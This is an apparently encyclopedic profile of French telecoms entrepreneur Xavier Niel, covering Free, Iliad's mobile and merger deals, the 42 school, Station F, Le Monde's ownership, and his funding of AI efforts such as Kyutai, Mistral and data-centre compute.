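# Xavier Niel: from Minitel services and Free to Iliad and AI investing

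## From Minitel services to Free, Iliad and Vodafone

Xavier Niel (born 1967) is a French telecoms entrepreneur who founded the internet provider Free and controls its parent company, Iliad. Money from those businesses now funds artificial intelligence (AI) research laboratories, start-ups and compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Niel favours open science, research whose papers, code and models anyone may use. He also argues for AI sovereignty, a country's or region's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. His telecoms career also shows how he has challenged larger firms.

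### Minitel and the first internet businesses

Minitel was a French network of screen-and-keyboard terminals that ran over telephone lines from the early 1980s to 2012. Private firms sold text services on it, which users reached by dialling a short code and paid for by the minute through their telephone bills. France Télécom, the state telephone company, collected the money for the firms, kept part of it and passed on the rest. The firms earned most from services that kept users connected longest.

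Niel dropped out of college in 1987, at 19, and founded a company that ran adult chat services on Minitel. To operate legally, he had to register as a provider under a licensing system that the state had designed for newspapers and magazines, so he acquired publishing licences. He has said that the business made him a millionaire, in today's money, by the age of 24.

In 1991 Niel bought Fermic Multimedia, a publisher of Minitel services, and renamed it Iliad. Some accounts, including *This hacker-turned telecom mogul could be Europe’s tech savior* (Walt, 2025), date the company's founding to 1999, but that is when it launched Free. Iliad's big Minitel success was 3617 ANNU, a reverse directory that let users look up the name behind a telephone number. It became one of the most profitable services on the network.

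In 1995, Niel also invested in Worldnet, one of the first French internet providers for the general public. Its owners sold it in 2000, shortly before the dot-com crash. Reported prices range from 30 to 50 million, some in euros and some in dollars, with about €40 million in the middle.

In May 2004 Niel spent a month in detention while magistrates investigated alleged procuring and misuse of company assets at sex shops in which he held shares. The courts dropped the procuring charge in August 2005, and in October 2006 they gave him a two-year suspended sentence over the misuse of company assets. Walt describes the offence as concealing that misuse.

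Free opened on 26 April 1999 with no subscription fee, so users paid only for the local telephone call. Two other providers had started similar services that month, but both limited connection time or the number of subscribers, and Free limited neither. Its income came from France Télécom, which paid interconnection fees to operators for the traffic they exchanged with it. The longer Free's users stayed online, the more France Télécom owed. This closely resembled the Minitel business, in which France Télécom had also passed on a share of the telephone bill.

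In May 2000 the investment bank Goldman Sachs paid €15 million for 4.79% of Iliad, which implies a company value of about €313 million. When the dot-com bubble burst, Iliad was losing money. It sold or closed several of its websites, and the main French banks refused to open an account for it.

### The Freebox

Broadband rescued the company, and the price Free charged for it depended on local-loop unbundling, a regulation that obliged France Télécom to rent out the copper lines between its exchanges and people's homes. Unbundling should have begun in 2000, but a dispute between the regulator and France Télécom delayed it until the end of 2002. Without unbundling, a rival could only resell France Télécom's wholesale broadband and pay for bandwidth on top. Once it took effect, Free could install its own equipment in the exchanges and rent each line for about €9 a month. The regulator put the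 cost of a line at €7.63, so France Télécom still made some money on each one. After paying for the line, Free had about €21 of a €29.99 subscription left to cover tax, its own network and a profit.

The plan also called for a single box that would provide internet, telephone and television. On a trip to Silicon Valley in late 2000, Niel and his engineers looked for a manufacturer that could supply one. They found none and decided to design it themselves. Free launched the Freebox on 19 September 2002 with broadband at €29.99 a month, when competing offers cost around €45.

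The first Freebox offered only internet access and malfunctioned frequently, though people often date the triple play (internet, telephone and television in one subscription) to that launch. Free added unlimited calls to French landlines in July 2003 and television that November, without changing the price. Once a customer had the line and the box, calls and channels cost Free little extra. France Télécom, the incumbent, had previously charged for every call that it now bundled in for nothing. It didn't launch its own box until 2004.

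Free gained more than 400,000 broadband subscribers in 2003. It earned more, at the same price, from each customer it moved from a resold line to an unbundled one, and the share of customers on unbundled lines rose from 3% in 2002 to more than 85% in 2009. The banks were still wary, so Iliad raised €95 million on the stock market in January 2004, with British and American investors buying about 80% of the shares. In 2008 Iliad bought Alice, Telecom Italia's French broadband business, for €775 million, then cut about a quarter of Alice's workforce.

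### Free Mobile and its effects

By 2009 three operators, Orange (the renamed France Télécom), SFR and Bouygues Telecom, had gone unchallenged in French mobile for more than a decade, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Fighting brands, competition, and consumers*. That December Arcep, the telecoms regulator, awarded Iliad a fourth licence for €240 million.

Free Mobile's own network reached 30% of the French population in November 2011, just above the 27% that its licence required by January 2012. A roaming agreement with Orange covered the rest, so Free Mobile could sell to the whole country from its first day, 10 January 2012, while it was still putting up masts.

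Free Mobile's main plan cost €19.99 a month for unlimited calls and texts plus mobile data. A basic plan cost €2. Neither plan tied customers to a contract or included a subsidised handset. Niel told the public that other companies had "milked" them "like dairy cows". Free Mobile signed up 5.2 million customers in its first year, about 8% of the market.

The incumbents warned that a price war would destroy jobs and deprive the networks of investment. The worry had some basis, since margins on expensive plans help to pay for masts and call centres, and Free relied on Orange's masts for much of its coverage.

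Consumers' gain from lower prices is hard to dispute. The French paid on average 17% more than Americans for telecoms services in 2011 but 27% less by 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Fighting brands and mobile phone plans* (2022). Relative to American prices, that is a fall of nearly 40%. However, a comparison between two countries can't show how much of the fall Free caused, or how.

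*Market Entry, Fighting Brands, and Tacit Collusion* (Bourreau, Sun and Verboven, 2021) takes up the second question. When Free Mobile arrived, all three incumbents launched cheap secondary brands at almost the same time. Economists call these "fighting brands" because a firm uses them to win customers from a cheap rival without cutting the price of its main product. The puzzle is why none of the three had successfully sold such a brand before. Bourreau, Sun and Verboven fitted a model of competition among a few firms to the French market and used it to examine whether launching a fighting brand was each incumbent's most profitable move, given what the others did.

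The launches of cheap brands by Orange, SFR and Bouygues Telecom were hard to explain as each firm's separate best response. They fitted better with the collapse of tacit semi-collusion, the paper's term for firms jointly holding back on one thing (here, the range of plans on sale) without an explicit agreement. A cheap brand from Orange would have taken some customers from SFR and Bouygues Telecom, but it would also have drawn Orange's own customers away from more expensive plans. All three kept their margins as long as they all held back. Free's entry raised the reward for taking customers from rivals, which made the restraint harder to keep up.

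Bourreau and colleagues found that consumers gained considerably, and more from the new variety of plans than from the incumbents' price responses. So Free's €19.99 plan accounted for only part of the benefit, much of which went to people who never became Free customers. The researchers inferred the collusion from a model, and a different estimate of the operators' costs or customers' tastes could change which launches look profitable. The gain from more choice of plans seems to me the more reliable finding.

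None of this addresses the warning about jobs and investment. Free did invest in its network. Its own 3G coverage reached 78% of the population by January 2015, and it bid €932 million for more spectrum later that year. Its fibre programme went less well. Free announced it in 2006 and had finished only slightly over half by 2012. At the end of 2015, Free had about 200,000 fibre customers, while Orange had more than a million. But one company's spending is weak evidence about the sector's. A fair test would need an estimate of how much all the operators would have spent, and how many people they would have employed, if Free had stayed out.

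### Abroad, and off the stock exchange

Niel's most ambitious attempt to repeat his earlier success failed. In August 2014 Iliad offered $16 billion for 56% of T-Mobile US, while the rival operator Sprint was preparing its own bid. Iliad gave up in October.

Iliad did much better in Italy. Two operators there, Wind and 3 Italia, wanted to merge, but the European Commission had concerns about competition. To win approval, they agreed in 2016 to sell a package of assets to a new entrant, and Iliad bought it for €450 million, as Leins (2025) recounts in *The French Billionaire Who Quietly Amassed a Telecom Empire*. Iliad Italia launched in May 2018, offering 30 gigabytes of data and unlimited calls for about €6 a month. It signed up a million customers in fifty days and had 12.6 million mobile customers by the end of 2025.

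In Poland, Iliad bought an established operator instead of starting one. Its 2020 offer valued the shares of Play, the country's largest mobile operator by subscribers, at €2.2 billion. Iliad added the cable company UPC Poland in 2022. It had sold most of its French and Italian mobile towers for €2 billion in 2019 to help pay for its investments.

In July 2021 Niel offered about $3.7 billion for the 29% of Iliad he did not own, and took the company off the Paris exchange. At the end of 2025 his family's holding company, Maya, controlled 98.88% of Iliad through a subsidiary called Iliad Holding. Iliad therefore has few outside shareholders who could object when it invests in something with a distant or doubtful return.

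Alongside Iliad, Niel has assembled a second group of operators through NJJ, a personal holding company that he set up in 2010. Leins lists the main purchases:

| Country | Operator | Takeover | Price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco | Monaco Telecom | 2014 | €321.8 million for 52% | NJJ |
| Switzerland | Salt, formerly Orange Switzerland | 2015 | CHF 2.8 billion | NJJ |
| Ireland | eir | 2018 | €3.5 billion deal for 64.5% | NJJ and Iliad |
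| Cyprus | Epic, formerly MTN Cyprus | 2018 | €260 million | Monaco Telecom |
| Malta | Epic, formerly Vodafone Malta | 2020 | €250 million | Monaco Telecom |
| Ukraine | Lifecell | 2024 | $524 million | NJJ |

Niel also holds large minority stakes in other operators, including about 40% of Millicom, which operates in Latin America, and 19.8% of Sweden's Tele2. An independent committee of Millicom's board argued that his 2024 offer significantly undervalued the company, but he continued to buy shares from other investors.

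The largest of these stakes is in Vodafone. Niel bought 2.5% of the British group in 2022, and his investment vehicle called for it to cut costs and operate in fewer countries. On 10 July 2026 he agreed to buy another 16.21% from e&, the Emirati operator formerly called Etisalat, for £4.4 billion. Le Maistre (2026), in *Xavier Niel splashes £4.4bn to become Vodafone's biggest shareholder*, put the price at about 13% above the market and noted that the purchase still needed approval. The Niel family set up a company, Vega, to buy the shares, so the stake sits outside Iliad. Ten days later Niel had already added to it while ruling out a takeover bid, according to Musset (2026), in *Xavier Niel consolide son emprise sur Vodafone tout en excluant une OPA*. He therefore has considerable influence over Vodafone but does not control it.

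### SFR, and back to three operators

In October 2025, Iliad, Orange and Bouygues Telecom jointly bid for most of SFR, but its owner, Altice France, rejected the offer. The three raised their bid, and in June 2026 the parties signed a memorandum of understanding at €20.35 billion. *French telcos agree trailblazing €20.35bn M&A deal* (Le Maistre, 2026) reported that the deal would reduce France's main network operators from four to three, in a market with more than 83 million active mobile connections. Bouygues Telecom would take about 52% of SFR's revenue, Free about 27% and Orange about 21%. Iliad's part would cost €6.2 billion and bring it some eight million customers. Roughly six million of those are with RED, SFR's low-cost brand, the kind of product the incumbents originally used to compete with Free.

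The deal is far from complete. Benoît Cœuré, who heads the French competition authority, said in June that it "ne va pas de soi" (roughly, "is not a given"), according to Satellifacts' *Rachat de SFR* (2026). *Competition watchdog to probe French telco merger* (Mann, 2026) explains that in July the European Commission referred Iliad's part of the deal to that authority, which will examine three legally separate but contractually linked mergers. Iliad had requested the referral. The authority expects its review to take at least eighteen months, according to Telecompaper's *France to scrutinise takeover of SFR*, which would be January 2028 if counted from July 2026.

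Orange nevertheless said in late October that it still expected to close the deal at the end of 2027. *Rachat de SFR* (Boero, 2026) reported that Orange was also waiting for court rulings in cases brought by staff representatives. If the authority meant eighteen months from the referral, the two timetables conflict. *SFR racheté* (Delacroix, 2026) summarised Arcep's guidance that nothing will change for SFR's 25 million subscribers before the end of 2027.

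The simplest explanation for why Free would help undo the four-operator market it created in France is that it now has mobile revenue to protect. In January 2012 it had no mobile customers, so low prices didn't reduce its existing mobile revenue, and every subscriber it gained came from a competitor. It now has about 15.9 million, and a price cut would reduce what it earns from all of them. The same calculation discouraged the three incumbents from cutting prices before 2012. Niel has also long advocated consolidation in European telecoms, as Mobile News' *Telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel to become Vodafone’s largest shareholder in £4.4bn deal* noted.

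The case for the merger rests on shrinking revenue. French operators' retail income was €9.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, down 2.5% from a year earlier and falling faster than in the previous two quarters, according to Arcep's *Les services de communications électroniques en France* (2026). Four national networks are expensive to maintain on falling revenue. Free can also point to its record on prices. In its November results, Iliad (2026) stressed that it had held subscribers' prices steady while price rises multiplied elsewhere in France.

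That restraint comes from a market that still has four operators. If Bourreau and colleagues are right, the danger in a market of three is that operators would gradually withdraw cheap plans, without any agreement between them, more than that prices would jump immediately. Free might behave differently from the three older operators, since its reputation depends on low prices. But Niel's Italian business exists because regulators attached conditions to a merger of two rivals, and it would be odd for the French authority to ignore that example.

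### What Iliad earns

Iliad took in €10.35 billion in 2025. For the first nine months of 2026, it reported services revenue of €7.33 billion, up 3.9% like for like, with growth of 9.9% in Italy and 2.4% in France. Because growth in France is slow, Torregano (2026), in *Iliad*, describes the group as a financial platform that uses money from its existing customers to fund cloud computing and AI.

Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs, investment and interest, matters most for this purpose. It rose 42% to €1.27 billion over the nine months, partly because Iliad spent less on radio spectrum. Iliad is targeting more than €1 billion for the whole year.

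But Iliad's net debt was €8.96 billion in the first quarter, according to Quartr's *Iliad S.A (ILIAD) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). By the end of September it had fallen to 2.1 times annual core earnings, or 3.0 times at Iliad Holding, where the family has borrowed more. All three big rating agencies raised their ratings of both companies during the year. So Iliad can put roughly a billion euros a year into new ventures, or pay it to Niel, without borrowing more. Paying for its share of SFR alone would take about six years of that money.

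## The 42 school, Station F, start-up investing and newspapers

Niel's best-known projects outside telecoms cost little compared with Iliad's spare cash of roughly €1 billion a year. Kima Ventures, his start-up fund, invests about €15 million a year. Station F, his start-up campus in Paris, cost €250 million, about three months of Iliad's spare cash.

He gives much the same reason for both, and for the programming school he founded. He says France had ideas but too few people starting companies and too few engineers to work in them. He told Walt that he wants "to have more people creating companies". In November 2024, he urged students at France's leading engineering school to found their start-ups in France and called for more training in AI (École Polytechnique, 2024).

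### Kima Ventures

Niel founded Kima in March 2010 with the entrepreneur Jérémie Berrebi. It makes seed investments, buying small stakes in companies that are just starting. By 2025 it was backing more than 120 founders a year with an average of roughly €125,000 each. Three people run it without an office. When Walt visited, managing partner Jean de La Rochebrochard was borrowing space at a start-up while choosing that week's investments for Niel to approve.

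A team that small, making more than two investments a week, can't study any company for long. Kima relies on a few big successes to pay for many failures. By mid-2025 it had about 1,450 companies in its portfolio and had backed 17 that reached a billion-dollar valuation, a little over 1%. Few of the 17 operate on a very large scale.

Those figures don't show how much money Kima has made. A seed investor's share shrinks each time a company issues new stock, and the fund gets no money from a high valuation until it sells its shares. Google bought one of Niel's early investments, the smart thermostat maker Nest, for $3.2 billion.

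Many of the founders Kima backed in its early years were American. It has since moved towards European founders, including those of several AI companies, so it now serves Niel's stated aim better.

### The 42 school

Niel opened 42, a programming school, in Paris in 2013. Its name comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and it has no tuition fees or teachers. Applicants who pass an online test spend about four weeks in the *piscine* (swimming pool), a trial in which they write programs every day, learning how on their own or from each other. The school picks its students from those who complete it.

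Students then complete a series of projects at their own pace. Fellow students mark each project by going through the code with the person who wrote it. This saves the school the cost of teaching staff and gives the markers practice reading other people's code, which working programmers spend much of their day doing.

Niel committed about €70 million to cover 42's building and its first ten years. With about a thousand new students a year, that comes to roughly €7,000 per student. The 42 network had 33 campuses by 2021 and now has more than 50, most of which depend on local partners for funding.

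It is harder to establish how well the school works. Many students leave for a job before they finish, so a low completion rate could be a good or bad sign. A high employment rate would also be ambiguous, because the school has already used the *piscine* to turn away many of the people who would have struggled. The most useful comparison, which nobody appears to have published, would be between applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out, several years later.

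Some critics saw the school as a way for Iliad to recruit developers cheaply, according to a Worldcrunch profile of Niel from around the end of 2014. Jacques-Antoine Granjon, a friend and co-investor of Niel's, replied that other rich people spend their money on art collections, whereas Niel had created a free school.

Granjon's reply is about generosity and doesn't answer the point about wages. Niel told students at École Polytechnique that one advantage of France is that founders can hire talented people who cost less than Americans and change jobs less often. Training more programmers should help keep French programmers' wages lower. But 42 would be an inefficient way to cut Free's wage bill, because any employer can hire its students and Iliad would get only a small part of the benefit. The students also get a free education in a well-paid trade.

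In October 2018 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, gave the school two months to stop filming students and staff continuously.

Niel has also backed a school for internet professions and Albert School, a business school that focuses on data. His latest purchase fits the pattern less well, since a bilingual school has no obvious connection with a shortage of programmers. *Xavier Niel rachète une nouvelle école après 42 et Hectar* (Musset, 2026) reports that his holding company NJJ won control of the Bilingual International School of Paris in December 2026. The school had gone into liquidation in September, and Niel won it in court, according to La Lettre's *Xavier Niel rachète la Bilingual International School of Paris* (2026).

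### Station F

Station F occupies the Halle Freyssinet, a former rail depot of about 34,000 square metres near Austerlitz station. Niel bought the building from the state railway company, along with surrounding land for housing and shops. In 2014 he expected to spend about €200 million and open Station F within two years. It cost a quarter more than planned and opened in June 2017. President Emmanuel Macron attended the opening ceremony.

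The campus houses about 1,000 start-ups a year and expects them to move out within two years. Founders get desks, mentoring from companies such as Google and Apple, and many other founders as neighbours. Station F's director, Roxanne Varza, was working for Microsoft in Paris when Niel emailed to ask her to compare similar places around the world. He then put her in charge of the whole project.

Niel wasn't sure at first that he could fill Station F. About 11,000 start-ups now apply each year, so at most one in eleven gets a place. This selection makes the campus's effect difficult to judge, because well-chosen start-ups would do better than average even if the desks and mentors contributed nothing.

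Station F also cannot ensure that its start-ups stay in France. Hugging Face, one of the best-known AI companies to have started there, later moved to New York. In 2014 the hope was that the campus would produce a French Google, but more than a decade later Walt still described a big European technology company as what was missing.

Niel's competitors told Worldcrunch they worried that the school and the campus would create a "Free generation" of young people who felt they owed him something. Nicolas Princen, a founder who had advised President Nicolas Sarkozy on digital policy, was more generous, saying Niel believes technology can redistribute wealth to people who start with nothing. Granjon conceded that the projects were "a bit of politics".

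Both readings could be true. The competitors had lost customers to Free and had good reason to be bitter, but a man who gives thousands of people an education or a first investment gains influence. Niel doesn't hide his interest in it. Le Grand Continent's *Pourquoi Xavier Niel ne veut pas être* (2026), an interview held at 42, presents him as someone who thinks he can change France more from outside government.

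### Buying Le Monde

Journalists at Le Monde, France's newspaper of record, held a controlling stake in the paper until 2010, according to Columbia Journalism Review. They gave it up because Le Monde was close to bankruptcy and needed about €100 million to cover its debts.

Niel bid for Le Monde with Pierre Bergé, the former business partner of the designer Yves Saint Laurent, and Matthieu Pigasse, an investment banker. The rival bid came from Orange and Prisa, the Spanish publisher of El País, so the paper would have had a telecoms owner whichever side won. Sarkozy, then president, favoured Orange and Prisa, but the journalists voted for Niel's group, as The Connexion's *Why Le Monde is still a must-read* recounts.

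The journalists, other staff and readers kept about a quarter of the company through the independence group (*pôle d'indépendance*). When the competition authority (*Autorité de la concurrence*) cleared the purchase, it noted that these internal shareholders could block certain decisions.

The three buyers added the weekly Le Nouvel Observateur in 2014. In 2015 Niel and Pigasse founded Mediawan, a film and television production group, with the producer Pierre-Antoine Capton. In 2020 Niel, on his own, bought the Nice-Matin group on the Riviera, France-Antilles in the French West Indies, and the racing paper Paris-Turf.

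### Who owns Le Monde now

Bergé's death in 2017 ended the balance between the three owners. The Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský then bought a stake in Pigasse's holding, which alarmed the newsroom. In 2019 the independence group gained the right to approve or reject any significant change in ownership.

Niel eventually bought out both men. Křetínský announced in September 2023 that he was selling his stake to Niel, according to INfluencia's *Le milliardaire tchèque Daniel Kretinsky revend à Xavier Niel ses parts* (2023). The following month, NJJ obtained clearance to buy all of Pigasse's shares in the company through which he held his stake. The European Commission's *Affaire M.11251* (2023) described Le Monde Libre, the holding company that controls the newspaper's publisher, as passing from joint control by Niel and Pigasse to sole control by NJJ.

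Niel then gave up that control, at least on paper. In 2021 he had created the Fund for Press Independence, a non-profit endowment with a six-member board. TheWrap's *Le Monde Acquired by Press Protection Endowment Fund* reported that the fund took over 99.9% of NJJ Presse, the company that held his Le Monde shares. OJIM's *Refonte de l'actionnariat en fonds de dotation* (2024), a chart from a partisan French media-watch site, dates the change to April 2024. The fund's statutes forbid it to sell its shares in the publisher.

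Prisa was the last outside shareholder in Le Monde Libre, with 20%. In December 2020 it had given NJJ an option to buy that stake for one euro and had agreed to recover only €10 million of the €30 million it had lent. It later contested the sale in court. Musset (2026), in *Xavier Niel, le patron de Free, bientôt seul maître à bord*, reported that by October 2026 Prisa was preparing to drop the case and the stake was to pass to the fund for one euro. Boursorama's *Le Monde et Prisa mettent fin à leur contentieux sur l'actionnariat* (2026) reported that on 18 November Le Monde and Prisa announced an agreement that confirmed Prisa's departure and provided for the two groups to share articles.

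Under those terms, the fund owns all of Le Monde Libre, and Niel personally keeps one share in the group. In February 2025, Le Monde Libre held 72.5% of the publisher and the independence group held 25.4%, according to OJIM's *L'apparence de l'indépendance* (2025).

Musset's headline nevertheless described Niel as becoming "seul maître à bord" (sole master on board), and OJIM says the independence is only apparent. The headline is wrong about ownership, because Niel can't sell the shares or leave them to his children, and so has given up whatever they were worth. Control is less clear-cut, because the fund's six directors decide how to vote almost three quarters of the publisher's shares. If Niel has a large say in who sits on that board, he still has some power over the company's budget and management.

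Niel has much less control over Le Monde's journalism, because the newsroom can veto the appointment of its director. Acrimed, a French group of media critics, argues that owners across the national press influence coverage through senior editors who are willing to listen to them, particularly at election time. The veto makes this difficult at Le Monde because an owner can't impose an editor.

The idea of non-profit ownership also has a long history at Le Monde. Jean Schwœbel, the first president of its journalists' association, argued in 1968 for press companies safe from financial speculation, according to Free Press Fund's *Free the press from the power of money*. The fund Niel created does much to achieve this.

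### A telecoms owner with newspapers

None of these safeguards covers access to politicians, which may be why a newspaper is valuable to a telecoms owner. Public authorities award mobile licences and radio spectrum, and they will decide whether Free can take over its part of SFR. An owner who can reach a minister by telephone has an advantage even if the newspaper's coverage is unaffected.

Niel's critics told Worldcrunch that he bought Le Monde for respectability and access to political leaders. Niel said that he had wasted less time trying to reach those leaders since the purchase, though he added that the privilege had been expensive. His admission is better evidence than anything the critics offered, and they cited no article that he had influenced.

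Niel probably lost little of this access by giving away the shares, because he now has other ways to get it. In February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris, he brought Macron and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to Station F. Philippe Moreau Chevrolet, a communications consultant, told Walt that anyone in technology who comes to France needs to meet two people, Macron and Niel.

The conflicts of interest are more direct at some of the smaller titles Niel has taken up in 2026. In September the government chose his offer for 60 Millions de consommateurs, a consumer magazine founded in 1970, in a sale run by the commerce minister. He agreed to take on 29 employees, according to La Lettre's *Xavier Niel reprend le magazine 60 Millions de consommateurs* (2026). Readers can reasonably expect the magazine to compare mobile plans, including Free's.

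Niel is also helping to fund Second Chapter, a new publication about European technology (Musset, 2026, *Xavier Niel participe au financement d'un nouveau média ambitieux sur la technologie*). Many of the companies it could cover have taken money from Kima. In June, *Xavier Niel* (Moulinet, 2026) named him as a future shareholder in a site that will report on the media business. The independence group's rights apply only to Le Monde and its sister titles, so journalists at Second Chapter and the media site will need their own protections.

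## How Niel's money reaches AI: labs, start-ups and compute

Niel often gets credit for AI spending that others pay for. He buys stakes in start-ups himself or through Kima. Iliad pays for research and chips, and it shares the cost of data centres with funds managed by InfraVia, a French investment firm. The largest sums are for data centres where construction has not started.

### Founding Kyutai

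In autumn 2023 Niel announced about €200 million for AI. French Tech Journal's *Xavier Niel's Plot To Win AI For France* reported that the money would fund a conference, a non-profit research lab and a supercomputer at Scaleway, Iliad's cloud computing company. The lab, Kyutai, opened in Paris that November with nearly €300 million. The two figures overlap because €100 million of Kyutai's budget came from Niel's package.

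French Tech Journal described the €100 million as Niel's, but Kyutai (2023) named Iliad as the donor. His family owns almost all of Iliad, so the difference matters more to the group's lenders than to him. The shipping group CMA CGM, which Rodolphe Saadé runs, gave another €100 million. Kyutai's third founder was Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

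Schmidt's contribution is less certain because Kyutai announced no figure for him. Filloux (2024), in *Kyutai, le commando français contre l'IA américaine*, reported that each of the three founders supplied a third, which fits the total. But at the launch Niel mentioned "many private partners", so other donors may account for some of the remaining €100 million.

Accounts also differ on the timing of the investment. Kyutai said at its launch that it had nearly €300 million "already invested in it". *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif* (Paquette, 2026) describes a promise to invest €300 million by 2027. A promise seems more likely, since a lab that started with six researchers could hardly have used that much money at once.

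In return for the money, the founders asked for open science. Filloux reported that Kyutai would not take out patents and would let anyone improve its models or build commercial products on them. The lab runs its models on Scaleway's computers. If Kyutai pays to use them, some of Iliad's donation comes back to the group as revenue.

Kyutai is still small. Paquette counted about 30 researchers in September 2026. Three months earlier, co-founder Alexandre Défossez said in Journal du Net's *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage* (2026) that the team had 22 people, including interns.

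### What Kyutai built

Kyutai's first big release was Moshi, a voice assistant it demonstrated in July 2024. Most voice assistants at the time chained separate programs together. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and another program read it aloud. Each program had to finish before the next could start, and the assistant couldn't listen while it was talking.

Moshi works directly on sound. A program called Mimi compresses speech into 12.5 frames a second, each a short set of codes that a language model can process much as it processes words. Moshi processes two streams of frames, the user's voice and its own, and repeatedly predicts the next frame of its own. Because it keeps processing the user's voice while it speaks, the user can interrupt it. It can also distinguish a murmur of agreement from an attempt to take over the conversation.

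Just before each piece of speech, Moshi also predicts the text of what it is about to say. In Kyutai's 2024 paper on the model, this step raised its score on a set of spoken general-knowledge questions from about 9% to 27%. Learning to speak still lowered the model's performance. On a different set of trivia questions, Moshi scored about 23%, compared with 56% for the text-only model Kyutai built it from.

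Moshi replied in about a fifth of a second, while ChatGPT's voice mode at the time took several seconds. OpenAI has since replaced that version. At the demonstration, Moshi replied so quickly that it tended to interrupt the researcher questioning it. In 2026, Défossez called it a research prototype because it can't use other software or reason through a problem before answering.

Hibiki, released in February 2025, uses the same two-stream design to translate spoken French into English while the speaker is still talking. It keeps the speaker's voice, also produces a written translation, and can run on a phone.

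Timing is the hard part of interpreting, because an interpreter who speaks too early has to guess how the sentence will end, and one who waits too long falls behind. Kyutai had few recordings of real interpreters, so it generated pairs of French and English speech. For each English word, the researchers used a text translation model to find how much of the French sentence someone would need to hear before that word became predictable. They delayed the English speech to match, and Hibiki learned the timing from those examples.

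Iliad said that Hibiki beat existing systems in translation quality, naturalness and likeness to the speaker's voice, according to Mobile Europe's *Iliad to invest €3bn in AI infrastructure, launches AI assistant*. Kyutai's own tests supported this. Listeners rated Hibiki more natural than Seamless, Meta's translation system, but less natural than human interpreters. That first version translated only from French into English.

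The lab has since added still images to Moshi and begun work on video. It is also developing world models, which predict how a scene will change and could help train robots and self-driving cars. Another project, Invincible Voice, helps people with motor neurone disease communicate.

Défossez told Journal du Net that Nvidia had built its PersonaPlex voice model on Moshi. He also said that the French AI company Mistral had drawn on Kyutai's speech recognition, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had drawn on the lab's speech synthesis. This reuse is better evidence of Kyutai's influence than download counts, because each company could have developed its own technology. It is also what the founders intended their money to achieve, since the lab gives its work away.

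### Gradium and Kyutai Transfer

Filloux noted that senior researchers at Facebook earned well over a million dollars a year, and that a non-profit foundation can't offer shares to make up for lower pay. In 2025 some of Kyutai's researchers got around this by starting a company, Gradium, which raised €60 million with help from Niel, Schmidt and Saadé.

The three men who fund Kyutai also own part of Gradium, a business that grew out of the lab. Open publication limits the advantage this gives them, because Gradium's competitors can read the same papers and use the same models, though they can't as easily hire the researchers who produced them. Kyutai's promise to publish everything doesn't cover Gradium, which can keep its own improvements secret.

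In summer 2026 Kyutai quietly opened a commercial arm, Kyutai Transfer. Its statutes allow it to sell consulting, training and technical assistance, and to create or buy stakes in other companies. Paquette broke the news in L'Informé, a business news site in which Niel is a shareholder, and asked whether the lab was following OpenAI. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later set up a commercial company alongside it to raise money.

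A Kyutai spokeswoman replied that Transfer would work like the commercial arms of other non-profits, such as the Institut Curie, a French cancer research centre, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. She said all of Kyutai's work, including work with commercial partners, would remain open. Paquette objected that billionaires hadn't founded either institution.

Kyutai's founders have promised money only until 2027 and the lab will need more, so their wealth doesn't settle whether its research will stay open. Kyutai can keep publishing while Transfer sells advice. OpenAI's commercial company needed investors, who expected a return on models that competitors couldn't copy. Transfer would come under similar pressure if it started selling products that depended on keeping Kyutai's models private, or if one of its partners wanted results before everyone else. Gradium already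 looks more like OpenAI than Transfer does, because it has investors to repay.

### Stakes in start-ups

Niel was an early investor in Mistral, which develops large language models and is France's best-known AI company. Saadé also invested. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, the largest funding round by any European technology company, according to *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The value of Niel's stake depends on how much of the company he still owns after several funding rounds.

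Iliad has also helped Mistral find users. In February 2025 Free offered its 15.5 million mobile subscribers a year of Le Chat Pro, Mistral's paid assistant, at no extra cost. The assistant would then cost €17.99 a month, nearly as much as Free Mobile's main plan at launch. Lennighan (2025), in *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI*, doubted that many customers would pay. Subscribers had to sign up by 10 August 2025, so the last free years ended in August 2026. The number who then paid would show whether the offer gave Mistral lasting customers.

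Kima's AI holdings include Hugging Face, where developers share open models; H, a Paris company that builds AI agents; and Poolside, whose models write software. Kima's early investments can help founders hire their first engineers, but they are too small to pay for training a large model.

Some of these investments also bring business to Iliad. Mistral and H, which Niel part-owns, have both rented compute from Scaleway, which belongs to the Iliad group he controls. This would be a concern if his money were paying their bills, because Scaleway's sales would then partly reflect his own spending. It is less of a concern with Mistral, since other investors supply most of its money.

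Mistral may not stay a large customer, because it has announced a €1.2 billion investment in data centres in Sweden and is a partner in a 1.4-gigawatt campus planned near Paris.

### Compute

Iliad's plans for compute overlap, and reports sometimes treat them as one investment:

| Project | Amount | Who pays | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaleway's AI chips | Part of the 2023 package | Iliad | Running |
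| OpCore's expansion | €2.5 billion | OpCore, which Iliad and InfraVia's funds own jointly | Older data centres running, larger ones planned |
| Montereau data centre | About €4 billion | OpCore | Land and power secured, awaiting permits |
| AION gigafactory | Nearly €10 billion | Iliad, partners and public customers | Bid for an EU contract, no winner yet |

In early 2025, Scaleway's customers included Mistral, H and the photo-editing company Photoroom. It had almost 5,000 advanced GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and Iliad called this the largest AI capacity on the commercial market in Europe. That number is small next to current plans, since the smallest sites the EU wants under its gigafactory programme would have 75,000 chips each.

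Iliad said in August 2026 that its cloud business had grown by 50%. *Deux ans et demi pour autoriser un data center IA en France* (Lellouche, 2026) reported that the company wouldn't give precise figures for Scaleway. The growth rate alone doesn't show how large the cloud business is.

Iliad made its best-known AI announcement in February 2025, just before the international AI summit in Paris. It said it would invest €3 billion, including €2.5 billion for OpCore, the company that runs its data centres. OpCore ran 13 data centres at the time, according to Vifflin in *Iliad to invest $3.1 billion to boost AI infrastructure in Europe*.

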